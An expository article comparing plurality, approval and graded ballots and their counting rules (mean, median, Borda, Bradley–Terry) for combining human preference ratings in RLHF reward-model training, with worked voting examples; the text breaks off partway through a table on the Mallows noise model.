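# Approval, Graded and Plurality Ballots for Combining Human Preference Ratings

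## What the three ballots record

Approval, graded and plurality ballots are formats in which people report their judgement of several alternatives. A plurality ballot names one alternative as the best. An approval ballot marks every alternative the person finds acceptable, whether one, several or none. A graded ballot gives each alternative a grade on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. The formats come from elections, and social choice theorists study them. Developers of AI systems now must also choose among them, because they train their systems on human judgements of competing outputs.

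The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer has a language model write two or more responses to a prompt and asks raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users, to judge them. These judgments are the preference data. Raters cannot judge everything the model will write, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that people would judge better. The developer then trains the language model further to write responses that score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early system of this kind, InstructGPT, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the reward model on their rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts.

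In an election, voters choose from a fixed list, and the count picks a winner from that list. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that a reward model, by contrast, has to score responses nobody has rated, using judgements from raters who each saw only a few responses, with only a few raters per response.

*Voting Procedures* (Brams and Fishburn, 2002) describes a voting procedure by two parts, what voters record on their ballots and how the ballots are counted. The same ballots can produce different winners under different counting rules. Suppose three raters give one response the grades 3, 6 and 6 and a rival the grades 5, 5 and 6. The rival wins on mean grade (5.3 against 5) but loses on median grade (5 against 6).

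### The ballots as rating interfaces

The table shows how a rater would vote on four responses if she thought A was excellent, B good, C poor and D bad. For each format, it gives her ballot, the number of different ballots the format allows, and how many of the six pairs of responses her ballot puts in order.

| Format | Interface | Her ballot | Possible ballots | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
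| Plurality | Pick the best of four | A | 4 | 3 |
| Approval | Thumbs up or down for each | A, B | 16 | 4 |
| Graded | 1–7 for each | A 7, B 5, C 2, D 1 | 2,401 | 6 |
| Pairwise choice | Pick the better of A and B | A | 2 | 1 |

A developer who has a rater's graded ballot can derive her approval ballot by setting an approval threshold, the lowest grade that counts as acceptable, and can derive her plurality ballot if only one response has the highest grade she gave. The grades can't be recovered from either of those ballots, and neither of the two can be derived from the other. An approval ballot of "A, B" doesn't show which response she prefers. A plurality ballot of "A" doesn't show whether she would accept B, or even A, because the best of four bad responses gets the same mark as the best of four good ones.

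In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four options. They chose four rather than two to get more from the effort of reading each prompt. They had also tried asking for an absolute number, but people struggled to make fine quantitative distinctions consistently. Even when picking a favourite, the researchers themselves agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on two of the tasks, compared with 25% for random picks.

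A thumbs up or down on every response is an approval ballot. Thumbs in a chat product usually give less information, since the user sees one response at a time and a missing thumb may mean that the user rejected the response or simply did not click. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected complete ballots in *Hidden Consensus*. Their 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three raters for each of 107 prompts. Raters accepted more than one response on 225 of the 321 ballots (70%) and rejected all three on six, answers that a plurality ballot cannot record.

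Chua and colleagues put more weight on another figure. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had approval from two of the three raters, and they read this as consensus that a single-winner count would hide. But the raters approved 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had approved responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. The raters' written reasons suggest that many approvals were considered, but raters this generous would produce a similar figure without any shared judgement, so the 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks.

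On the same screen, InstructGPT's raters graded each response's overall quality from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about particular faults, such as whether it ignored the instruction or contained violent content, and ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The reward model learned only from the rankings. The yes-or-no items resemble approval marks, but each concerns one property, so a response can be dull without having any of the listed faults.

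The standard source of preference data is the pairwise choice, a two-option plurality ballot in which a rater sees two responses and picks the better one. Some datasets record more than the choice. In MultiPref, one of two datasets examined in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024), raters could also declare a tie and say whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. In the other, HelpSteer2, each response has its own grade from 1 to 5. Zhang et al. subtracted these grades to get pairwise preferences, treating a difference of one as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

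### The Bradley–Terry loss

To train a reward model on pairwise choices, a developer needs a formula that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives responses A and B to the same prompt the scores r(A) and r(B), the model puts the probability that a rater chooses A at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The Bradley–Terry loss for a recorded choice of A over B is the negative logarithm of that probability:

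loss = −log P(A over B) = log(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all recorded choices. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance of each is 50%, and the loss is 0.69 whichever one the rater chose. If A leads by one point, the predicted chance of A is 73%, and the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Developers can use the same formula for a ranking by splitting it into pairs, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. For their best-of-four ballots, Ziegler and colleagues used an extension in which the predicted chance of a response is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four. With two responses, this is the same as the formula above.

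The difference between two responses' fitted scores reflects how many raters prefer each one, not how strongly they prefer it. If 70 of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting difference is log(70/30), about 0.85, whether the 70 were enthusiastic or barely cared. Because only differences enter the formula, adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the loss, and OpenAI had to set the zero point of InstructGPT's reward model by a separate convention. When many raters with different tastes supply the choices, the loss also acts implicitly as a voting rule, the Borda count, which scores a response by the share of raters who prefer it to a randomly drawn rival.

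### Two responses, and more than two

With two responses, plurality is simple majority, so the response that more than half of the raters choose wins. Approval also picks the majority choice, but only among raters who approve exactly one response. Suppose *a* raters approve only A, *b* approve only B, *c* approve both and the rest approve neither. A's total is *a* + *c* and B's is *b* + *c*. The difference is *a* − *b*, which doesn't depend on the raters who approve both or neither.

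The two formats then agree on the winner as long as the raters who marked both or neither have no preference in the pair, or have preferences that cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 raters like A slightly better, 25 of them find both acceptable and mark both, and the other 40 raters mark only B. A wins the forced choice by 60 to 40, but B wins the approval vote by 65 to 60. An approval ballot affects a contest of two only if it marks exactly one option, and if every rater marks only her favourite, the two formats give the same result. Graded ballots under the mean rule can pick a different winner from the majority's even in a pair, because a few large differences can outweigh many small ones.

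Approving both responses in a pair doesn't affect which one wins, but those approvals do matter when a developer pools scores across pairs. Suppose ten raters see four responses to one prompt in two separate pairs. All ten approve both A and B, and they split evenly on which is better. In the other pair, six approve only C and four approve only D. C has the highest share of pairwise wins, at 60% against 50% for A and B, even though A and B have ten approvals each and C has six. A reward model that has to rank all four would need information on how the pairs compare with each other, which the pairwise choices don't contain.

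The difference between the formats is clearer when the ballot has a third response. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group choosing a restaurant, where 52% prefer the Chinese one and 48% the Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and the 52% split evenly between them, each floor gets 26% and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality. With approval ballots, the 52% could approve both floors, and the Chinese restaurant would still win. Responses sampled from a language model on the same prompt often differ as little as the two floors.

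Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, supply a case in which raters are uncertain about a fact. Two people label a photograph of a big cat. One is sure that it shows a cheetah or a leopard, the other that it shows a cheetah or a jaguar. If each may give only one answer, the first may say leopard and the second jaguar, and the two labels together point nowhere. If each marks every answer she thinks possible, cheetah has two marks and the others one each. A single choice asks for the answer a rater thinks most likely, and this kind of approval ballot asks for all the answers she has not ruled out. (Shah and colleagues add that raters need a suitable payment rule, since otherwise they could simply mark everything.)

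How much a plurality ballot loses here depends on how raters choose between their two candidates. If each rater tosses a fair coin, cheetah gets about half the votes in a large crowd and the two wrong answers get about a quarter each, so plurality still finds the right answer, though it needs more raters. But if everyone in the first group leans slightly toward leopard and everyone in the second leans slightly toward jaguar, nobody votes for cheetah, and adding more raters doesn't help.

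### Error or conflict

The cheetah example assumes that the photograph shows one animal and that a rater who says leopard is wrong. Chua and colleagues, however, told their participants that there was no single correct answer and that they wanted personal judgements, so participants could disagree without any of them being mistaken. An approval mark meant "this could be the right answer" in the cheetah example and "this is acceptable to me" in their study.

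The error view holds that a correct answer exists and each ballot is a noisy observation of it. Conitzer (2012) starts from this idea in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* and asks which voting rules give the best statistical guess under some pattern of noise. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) sets out a simple pattern under which plurality does so. Each rater names the correct response with probability p and any particular wrong one with a smaller probability q. If k of n raters name a given response and it is correct, the probability of seeing those ballots is p^k × q^(n − k), which is largest for the response with the most votes. The raters who all lean away from the cheetah violate the assumption that p exceeds q.

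On the conflict view, the raters want different things and none of them need be mistaken. A count then settles whose wishes prevail, and it has to be justified by fairness or by the total benefit to the people concerned. With two responses, the choice of view makes little difference to which rule to use. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) justifies simple majority both as the only rule that meets a short list of fairness conditions and as a rule that picks the response more likely to be correct when each rater is right more often than not. With three or more responses, the two justifications may not support the same rule.

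Which view fits depends partly on what the developer wants from the raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. InstructGPT's designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A rater who departs from those preferences is wrong by definition, so it makes sense to check her ratings against answers the designers have written. Coyne argues that if she instead represents a divided public, such checks are inappropriate, as is any test that treats agreement among raters as a sign of quality.

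Zhang and colleagues found conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, and examined samples by hand to find the causes. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled conflicts, respectively, and faulty outputs in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste. This is good evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, although it rests on their own judgment of what divided the raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a third possibility, that some raters have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

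Pairwise choices from anonymous raters cannot show why the raters disagree, however many choices a developer collects. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for a simple model. An even split between A and B could come from raters who all waver, from two camps with fixed and opposite tastes, or from raters who all see a tie and pick at random because the form requires a choice. Asking each rater the same question twice separates the fixed camps from the rest, because their members give the same answer both times. An option to abstain reveals the ties. The proof assumes that a rater's second answer does not depend on the first, but people who remember their first answer will look more settled than they are. Splits are even harder to interpret when each item has few raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that in its own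 hate speech data, with three raters per item, a two-to-one split may reflect a different threshold for offence or one person's misreading.

The choice of ballot depends partly on whether the question has a correct answer. Suppose six of ten raters think response A is best and B is acceptable, while the other four think C is best and B is acceptable. A wins on plurality ballots with six votes, and B gets none. B wins on approval ballots with ten. If the responses answer a factual question, one format is the better guide to the truth for such raters, and a developer can find out which by testing both on questions with known answers. If the responses are three ways to word a letter of condolence, there is no known answer to test against. Somebody must first decide whether it is fairer to choose A, which delights six raters but fails the other four, or B, which all ten accept but nobody likes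 best. Only then does it make sense to ask which ballot is better at producing the fairer outcome.

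## How the counting rules reach different winners

Suppose 100 raters grade three responses (A, B and C) to one prompt on a scale from 0 to 5, and their grades follow three patterns.

| Raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

All the raters report honestly (if some exaggerated, the results below could change). On plurality ballots, A wins with 40 votes against 35 for C and 25 for B. But the other 60 raters all gave A a zero, and A would lose head-to-head against either rival by 60 to 40. B would also beat C by 65 to 35. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others, and A is the Condorcet loser, which loses to each of the others. In a runoff between the two plurality leaders, C would beat A, but B would be excluded because it came third.

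With approval ballots, the result depends on the approval threshold.

| Lowest grade that counts as approval | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 40 | 100 | 60 | B |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 35 | B |
| 4 or 5 | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |

At a threshold of 3, every rater approves B. At 4, each rater approves only her favourite, so the totals are the same as under plurality.

We can compute both the mean and the median from this table. A grade of 3 counts as an approval at thresholds 1, 2 and 3 but not at 4 or 5, so a response's mean grade is the sum of its approval shares over all five thresholds. The sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 3.50 for B, 2.00 for A and 2.25 for C. The median is the highest threshold at which more than half of the raters approve. It is 3 for B, 2 for C and 0 for A, so B wins under both rules.

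The two rules disagree about the next two responses, P and Q, which five raters grade.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.2 |

P wins on the median and Q on the mean. Four of the five raters prefer Q, so the median rule goes against a large majority. If the two 5s for Q had come from raters 4 and 5 instead, three of the five would prefer P. The medians and means would be the same, so the mean rule would go against the majority. Both are calculated separately for each response, regardless of which rater gave which grade.

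### Near-duplicate responses

A wins the plurality count because the 60 raters who prefer both B and C to A split their votes between them. The restaurant with two floors lost for the same reason. Conitzer and colleagues define *clones* strictly, as two alternatives that no voter ranks a third one between. B and C are clones because every rater puts A either first or last. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing one never changes whether some other alternative wins. Plurality fails this test because A would lose to B by 60 to 40 if C were removed. The definition concerns only rankings, so clones need not resemble each other. For example, the 35 raters who favour C put B two grades below it.

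The same thing seems to have happened in the 1970 election for a US Senate seat in New York. The conservative James Buckley won with 39% of the vote, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, took 37% and 24%. Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, consider it almost certain that a majority preferred either liberal to Buckley. They cite an estimate that with approval ballots Goodell, who came last, would have won with about 59%, against about 55% for each of the others. Like B in the profile, Goodell was acceptable to many supporters of both rivals. However, his estimated lead is only four points and depends on assumptions about whom voters would have approved.

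The Borda count has the opposite fault, since a duplicate can help the response it copies. Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add B′, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below it. 60% of raters still prefer A to each rival. B has 40% support against A and 100% against B′, an average of 70%, so B now wins even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. When a developer samples several responses from one model, the number of near-copies can therefore decide which response scores highest.

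Approval, the mean and the median are independent of clones as long as raters judge each response on its own, so that A's grades are the same whether or not C is shown. A's victory at an approval threshold of 4 therefore has a different cause from its victory under plurality, although the totals are identical. The 35 raters who favour C don't think B is good enough to approve, so A would still beat B by 40 to 25 if C were removed. If those raters instead always approved the best response on offer, they would approve B once C was gone, and approval would be open to the same vote-splitting as plurality.

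### Majority favourites and Condorcet winners

The majority criterion requires a response to win if more than half of the raters rank it first. No response in the 100-rater profile has that much support, so suppose instead that 60 raters rate A at 5, B at 3 and C at 0, and 40 rate A at 0, B at 5 and C at 0. Plurality and the median rule both elect A, as the criterion requires, with medians of 5 for A and 3 for B. But B wins on approval at a threshold of 3, by 100 to 60, and on the mean, by 3.8 to 3.0.

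Whether the majority criterion is worth having depends on what the grades represent. If they measure how much each rater would benefit, the 60 raters lose two points each when B is chosen, or 120 in all, and the 40 raters lose five points each when A is chosen, or 200 in all. Someone who wants the largest total benefit should choose B and give up the criterion, while someone who thinks a majority is entitled to its first choice should reject both the mean and approval. Brams (1988), in *Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?*, addresses the related worry that approval favours bland candidates. He sees it as an advantage of approval that a candidate whom a minority loves and the majority detests tends to lose. That is a good answer for A in the 100-rater profile, but a weaker one here, where the losing candidate is the favourite of 60 raters out of 100.

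The median rule meets the majority criterion whenever the majority gives its favourite the top grade and everything else a lower one, because the favourite's median is then 5 and no rival's can be. Raters who do not give their favourite the top grade lose this guarantee, as happened to the four who preferred Q to P.

Some rules that count only rankings are built to elect the Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule, for instance, counts the pairwise contests each alternative wins. The Borda count can miss both a Condorcet winner and a majority favourite, as An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting*, a study of training losses as voting rules. In the example with B′, A was both. But Donald Saari proved in 1985 that the Borda count never ranks a Condorcet winner last or a Condorcet loser first. Every other rule that awards fixed points by rank, including plurality, can do both.

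Brams and Fishburn's case for approval rests largely on a condition under which it always elects a Condorcet winner. Suppose each rater sorts the responses into two groups, good and bad, is indifferent within each group, and approves exactly the good ones. For any two responses, only the raters who approve exactly one of them affect the difference between their totals. Under this condition, those are also the only raters who prefer one of the two to the other. The response with the most approvals therefore cannot lose a pairwise contest.

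Plurality can fail to elect the Condorcet winner even when raters have two-level preferences, meaning they simply like or dislike each response. In an example adapted from Brams and Fishburn, one rater likes only A, ten like only B, and ten like A and C equally. A has 11 approvals and is the Condorcet winner. But if each rater must name one response and the last ten split evenly between A and C, B wins with ten votes to A's six. Brams and Fishburn prove that, except for approval, every system in which voters name candidates without ranking them can fail in this way, including one that makes everybody name exactly two. They also prove that approval is the only one of these systems that never gives a voter with two-level preferences a reason to misreport.

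The theorem's usefulness depends on how often people think in two levels, as is natural for a yes-or-no property such as whether a program runs. All 100 raters in the profile see three levels, so the theorem does not apply to them, and approval elects the Condorcet winner at a threshold of 3 but not at 4. Fishburn and Brams (1981), in *Approval voting, Condorcet's principle, and runoff elections*, make a weaker claim for such voters, arguing that approval is better than plurality with a runoff at allowing sincere voters to elect the Condorcet winner.

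### Arrow's theorem

Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so whichever response wins, a majority prefers another. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the response with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, elects B.

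Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer rule would remove the difficulty. His theorem covers rules that turn individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking. He asked that such a rule

- accept any combination of individual rankings;
- return a complete ranking with no cycles;
- rank A above B if every individual does; and
- let the collective order of A and B depend only on how individuals order A and B.

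The last condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, where one person's preference for A over B always prevails, meets all four.

Most ranking rules, including the Borda count, violate the last condition. Suppose 60 raters rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A. B wins under the Borda count, with 70% support against a random rival to A's 60%. If the 40 then move C to last place, A's support rises to 80% and A wins, even though no rater has changed their ranking of A relative to B.

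The theorem does not cover graded ballots, because two raters with the same ranking can submit different grades, and the rule may treat those ballots differently. The mean rule satisfies the counterpart of each of the theorem's conditions. It accepts any grades and returns an order without cycles. If everyone grades A above B, A has the higher mean. The comparison of A and B depends only on their grades, and no single rater dictates the result. The median rule also satisfies these conditions. Balinski and Laraki (2007), who advocate the median rule, claim in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* that their theory avoids all the impossibilities of the traditional one.

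This is true of the ballot's form, but in practice the problem can return in two ways. First, raters may grade responses relative to one another. Of the 100 raters, 60 gave A 5, B 3 and C 0, and 40 gave A 0, B 5 and C 0, so B won on the mean. If C is removed and each rater stretches her grades so that her best response gets 5 and her worst gets 0, the 60 now give B a 0, and A wins by 3.0 to 2.0. The rule still satisfies independence with respect to the grades it receives, but those grades depend on whether C is present, even though every rater gave C a 0.

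### Comparing grades between raters

The second difficulty is that one rater's 3 may not mean the same as another's. In the 100-rater profile, suppose the 75 raters who gave B a 3 had given it a 1 and left their other grades alone. Every ranking is unchanged, so B is still the Condorcet winner, but its mean falls to 2.00 and its median to 1, and C wins under both rules. This result is reasonable if the 75 think B is poor. But they would cast the same ballots if they were only stricter about middling work and meant by 1 what others mean by 3, and then C would win only because of how they use the scale.

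A cautious developer might trust only the order of each rater's grades. The rule must then give the same result whenever a rater replaces her grades with others in the same order. Such a rule uses only rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. Graded ballots help only to the extent that the grades carry information beyond their order and that this information is comparable across raters.

The mean and the median are affected by different grading habits, as P and Q show. Suppose raters 4 and 5 are harsh, and correcting for this adds three points to each of their grades. The medians become 3 for P and 5 for Q, so Q now wins under the median rule. The gap between the means remains 1.4, because adding a constant to all of one rater's grades raises both means equally. This holds only if every rater grades every response. If harsh raters grade one response and lenient raters the other, the constants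 no longer cancel. The mean is also sensitive to the spread of each rater's grades. A rater who uses only 2, 3 and 4 can put at most two points between two responses, while one who uses the whole scale can put five between them.

The mean also depends on the distances between grades. If the scale consisted of words, a developer would have to choose a number for each one. The developer could keep 0 and 5 but count the third grade from the bottom as 0.5 instead of 2 and the fourth as 4.5 instead of 3. The grades would stay in the same order, but P's mean would be 2.7 and Q's would be 2.3, so P would win. P wins by the median with either set of numbers.

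In *Majority judgment* (2010), Balinski and Laraki propose that voters and judges evaluate each candidate in a common language of qualitative grades, and that the collective grade be the median. The best argument for the median is that words like "good" and "fair" have an order but no agreed distance between them, so averaging them requires an assumption about those distances that taking the median does not. A few extreme grades also move a median less than they move a mean. But the method depends on raters sharing a common language. Judges with shared training may have one, while raters who have never discussed what "fair" means may not, and a median of their grades is open to the harsh-rater problem above.

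One argument for the mean is that the median can stay the same however low a large minority's grades are. If 51 raters give a response 3 and 49 give it 0, its median is 3, and it beats a response that all 100 raters grade 2. Under the mean, the second response wins by 2.00 to 1.53. On the conflict view, this matters because the 49 raters who gave 0 could be people whom the response would harm. On the error view, the mean makes better use of small samples if honest raters' errors are roughly bell-shaped, since the median then needs about 57% more raters for the same precision. But the median can be more precise if a few raters are badly careless.

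The mean is also consistent when a developer pools batches of ratings. In the example below, two batches of three raters grade the same two responses.

| | First batch | Second batch | Pooled median |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 2, 2 (median 2) | 0, 5, 5 (median 5) | 2 |
| Q | 1, 1, 5 (median 1) | 4, 4, 5 (median 4) | 4 |

P has the higher median in both batches, but Q has the higher median when the developer combines the batches. The mean rule cannot produce this reversal if every rater grades both responses, because the difference between the pooled means is a weighted average of the differences in the two batches.

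The mean is the better rule if the grades measure benefit on a common scale with equal steps, and the median is better if raters share only the order of the grades and what each one stands for. If neither assumption is plausible, the developer has to use rankings instead.

### The charge of indeterminacy

Approval ballots also have a comparability problem, because raters may set different thresholds for approval. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, consider it serious enough to rule out approval voting as a reform. They too begin with the 1970 Senate election and agree that plurality needs replacing. But they object that a voter who ranks A over B over C can sincerely approve either A alone or both A and B, and that this choice can decide the election.

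They prove that when there are three or more candidates and voters can turn a ranking into more than one ballot, there are always profiles for which every possible ranking of the candidates can result. No voter changes her mind or votes insincerely. Their own example has 15 voters, of whom six rank A, C, B, five rank B, C, A and four rank C, B, A. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 9 to 6 and B by 10 to 5. But any of the three can win on approval ballots, depending on how many voters in each group approve their second choice. (Saari and Van Newenhizen claim that every order can occur in this example. With exactly 15 voters the order A, C, B can't, since A has six approvals and B at least five, which leaves no whole number for C in between. It can occur if each group is twice as large.)

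The 100-rater profile is also completely indeterminate in their sense. B is the second choice of 75 raters and C of 25. The table shows how the result changes with how many raters approve their second choice.

| Approve B as second choice (of 75) | Approve C as second choice (of 25) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 25 | 35 | A, C, B |
| 12 | 0 | 40 | 37 | 35 | A, B, C |
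| 75 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 35 | B, A, C |
| 75 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 45 | B, C, A |
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 25 | 45 | C, A, B |
| 20 | 25 | 40 | 45 | 60 | C, B, A |

All six orders are possible, but not necessarily equally likely. B is certain to win if at least 36 of the 75 raters approve it. If every rater tossed a coin to decide whether to approve her second choice, B would win about 998 times in 1,000. A can win only if at least 61 of the 75 raters withhold approval from B. That could easily happen if they shared a strict threshold, but it is very unlikely to happen through random variation. Saari and Van Newenhizen recognise that any statement about likelihood needs a probability model. They show that their results hold across whole regions of profiles, not just in isolated examples, so the probability is positive but not necessarily large.

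Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988) replied in the same journal issue with *The responsiveness of approval voting*. They accept the mathematics but argue that the indeterminacy is a virtue, because voters with the same ranking can differ in how much they like their second choice, and approval ballots let that difference affect the result. They add that data from a recent election show that the Borda count, which Saari and Van Newenhizen favour, is highly vulnerable to strategic voters.

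In *Is approval voting an 'unmitigated evil'?*, Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) object that the reply asserts the benefits without weighing them against the costs. They claim that the region of indeterminacy includes most profiles, and that minor fluctuations in voters' decisions or a small maverick group could change the winner. The first claim is less damaging than it sounds, since the 100-rater profile is in that region and B is still very hard to beat there unless many raters apply a strict threshold. The second is a concern when approval totals are close, as they may often be with only a few raters per response.

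Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, restate the defence with a test for which candidates can win when approval ballots are sincere. The test rules out a candidate only if, for some rival, the voters who rank that rival first and the candidate last outnumber those who prefer the candidate to that rival. In the 100-rater profile, 35 raters put C first and A last, and 40 prefer A to C, so A can win. Brams and Sanver accept that approval will sometimes elect a Condorcet loser. They argue that voters' judgements of who is acceptable should take precedence over such criteria, since a ranking doesn't show whether a voter accepts only her first choice or everyone but her last.

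They also prove that if voters know one another's preferences and can coordinate, a Condorcet winner is the only outcome that no coalition could overturn to its members' advantage. This is somewhat reassuring for an election with good polling, but paid raters who work separately and never see a running total have no way to reach such an outcome.

Fixing the number of approvals, for instance with an interface that asks for the best two of three, removes the indeterminacy but can prevent a candidate who beats each of the others head to head from winning. Brams and Sanver give an example with 17 voters: six rank A, B, C; four rank B, A, C; four rank B, C, A; and three rank C, A, B. Head to head, A beats B by 9 to 8 and C by 10 to 7. But B wins by 8 to 6 over A if everyone names one candidate, and by 14 to 13 if everyone names two. A can win only if some voters name one and others two.

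Saari and Van Newenhizen's theorem also covers cardinal voting, in which voters choose their own points for each candidate, so graded ballots have the same property. Moving B from 3 to 1 changed the winner of the 100-rater profile without changing any rankings. Removing this property would make graded ballots subject to Arrow's theorem again, because they avoid it by letting the result depend on more than rankings. The dispute is about whether the additional information is worth having. It is if raters' thresholds reflect what they think of the responses. If the thresholds mostly reflect how each rater interpreted the word "acceptable", Saari and Van Newenhizen have the stronger argument.

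A developer can address this before collecting ballots by giving raters a concrete meaning for approval, such as "I would send this reply without changing it". Collecting grades also helps because, unlike approval marks alone, grades let the developer count approvals at every threshold and see whether the winner changes, as it does between thresholds of 3 and 4 in the 100-rater profile.

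## Recovering a correct answer from approval and single-choice ballots

Suppose that one response is correct and that raters disagree only because they make mistakes. The best counting rule is then the one that finds the correct response most often, which depends on the mistakes raters make. Researchers describe these mistakes with a noise model. For approval ballots, *Epistemic Selection of Costly Alternatives* (2023) defines a noise model as the probability of each possible ballot given each possible truth. The maximum likelihood rule chooses the response that, if correct, would make the ballots cast most probable. If all responses were equally likely to be correct beforehand, this is also the response most likely to be correct given the ballots.

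For example, suppose three raters choose between responses A and B, and each picks the correct one 70% of the time. If two choose A and one chooses B, these ballots have probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 if A is correct and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 if B is correct. A is therefore the maximum likelihood answer, and it is correct with probability 0.147/(0.147 + 0.063), or 70%.

A voting rule cannot be the maximum likelihood rule for any model with independent votes if pooling two batches that agree can reverse its result. When raters err independently, the likelihood of the pooled ballots is the product of the likelihoods of the batches, so a response that is likelier to be correct in both batches must also be likelier in the pool. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) recounts the general result, which Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2005. Pooling can reverse the median rule's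 result, as it did with the two batches of grades for P and Q. The median may still be a good estimate of a single response's true grade, but estimating that grade is a different task from identifying the correct response.

### The Mallows model

A popular noise model for rankings comes from the statistician Colin Mallows. It assumes a true ranking of the responses and makes a rater's own ranking less probable the further it is from the truth:

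P(ranking) = φ^d / Z.

Here d is the distance between the two rankings, φ is a noise level between 0 and 1, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At φ = 0 every rater reports the true ranking, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. The usual distance is Kendall tau, the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The table shows the model for three responses whose true order is A, B, C, with φ = 0.5.

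| Rater's ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 5% |

A model of rankings also describes simpler ballots if we assume that each rater marks the responses at the top of her ranking. If each rater chooses one response, A gets 57% of the votes on average, B 29% and C 14%. If each rater must approve exactly two, 86% of raters approve A, 71% approve B and 43% approve C.

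### When counting approvals is optimal

Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, study k-approval ballots, on which every rater approves exactly k responses. They ask whether the maximum likelihood rule for identifying the best response ever differs from the obvious method of adding up the approvals.

Under Kendall tau distance, the responses with the most approvals are exactly the ones most likely to be best, for any set of k-approval ballots and any noise level strictly between 0 and 1. They are therefore easy to compute, whereas finding the response most likely to be best from full rankings under the same model is intractable in general.

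Four other distances give a different answer. The Cayley distance is the smallest number of swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other, where any two responses can be swapped, however far apart. The Hamming distance is the number of positions where the rankings differ. The footrule adds up how many places each response has moved, and the maximum displacement is the largest of those moves.

Procaccia and Shah's counterexample has four responses and five raters. Two raters approve B and C, one approves A and D, one approves A and B, and one approves A and C. A, B and C therefore have three approvals each, and D has one. Under the Kendall tau distance, A, B and C are equally likely to be best, but under the Cayley, Hamming and maximum displacement distances, B and C are both more likely to be best than A.

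The Cayley case can be worked by hand. With four responses and two approvals, the probability of a ballot depends only on how many of the true top two it contains. A ballot with one of them is φ times as probable as a ballot with both, and a ballot with neither is 2φ²/(1 + φ) times as probable. At φ = 0.5, these factors are 1/2 and 1/3. The next table shows the product of the factors for all five ballots.

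| True top two | B, C (two ballots) | A, D | A, B | A, C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
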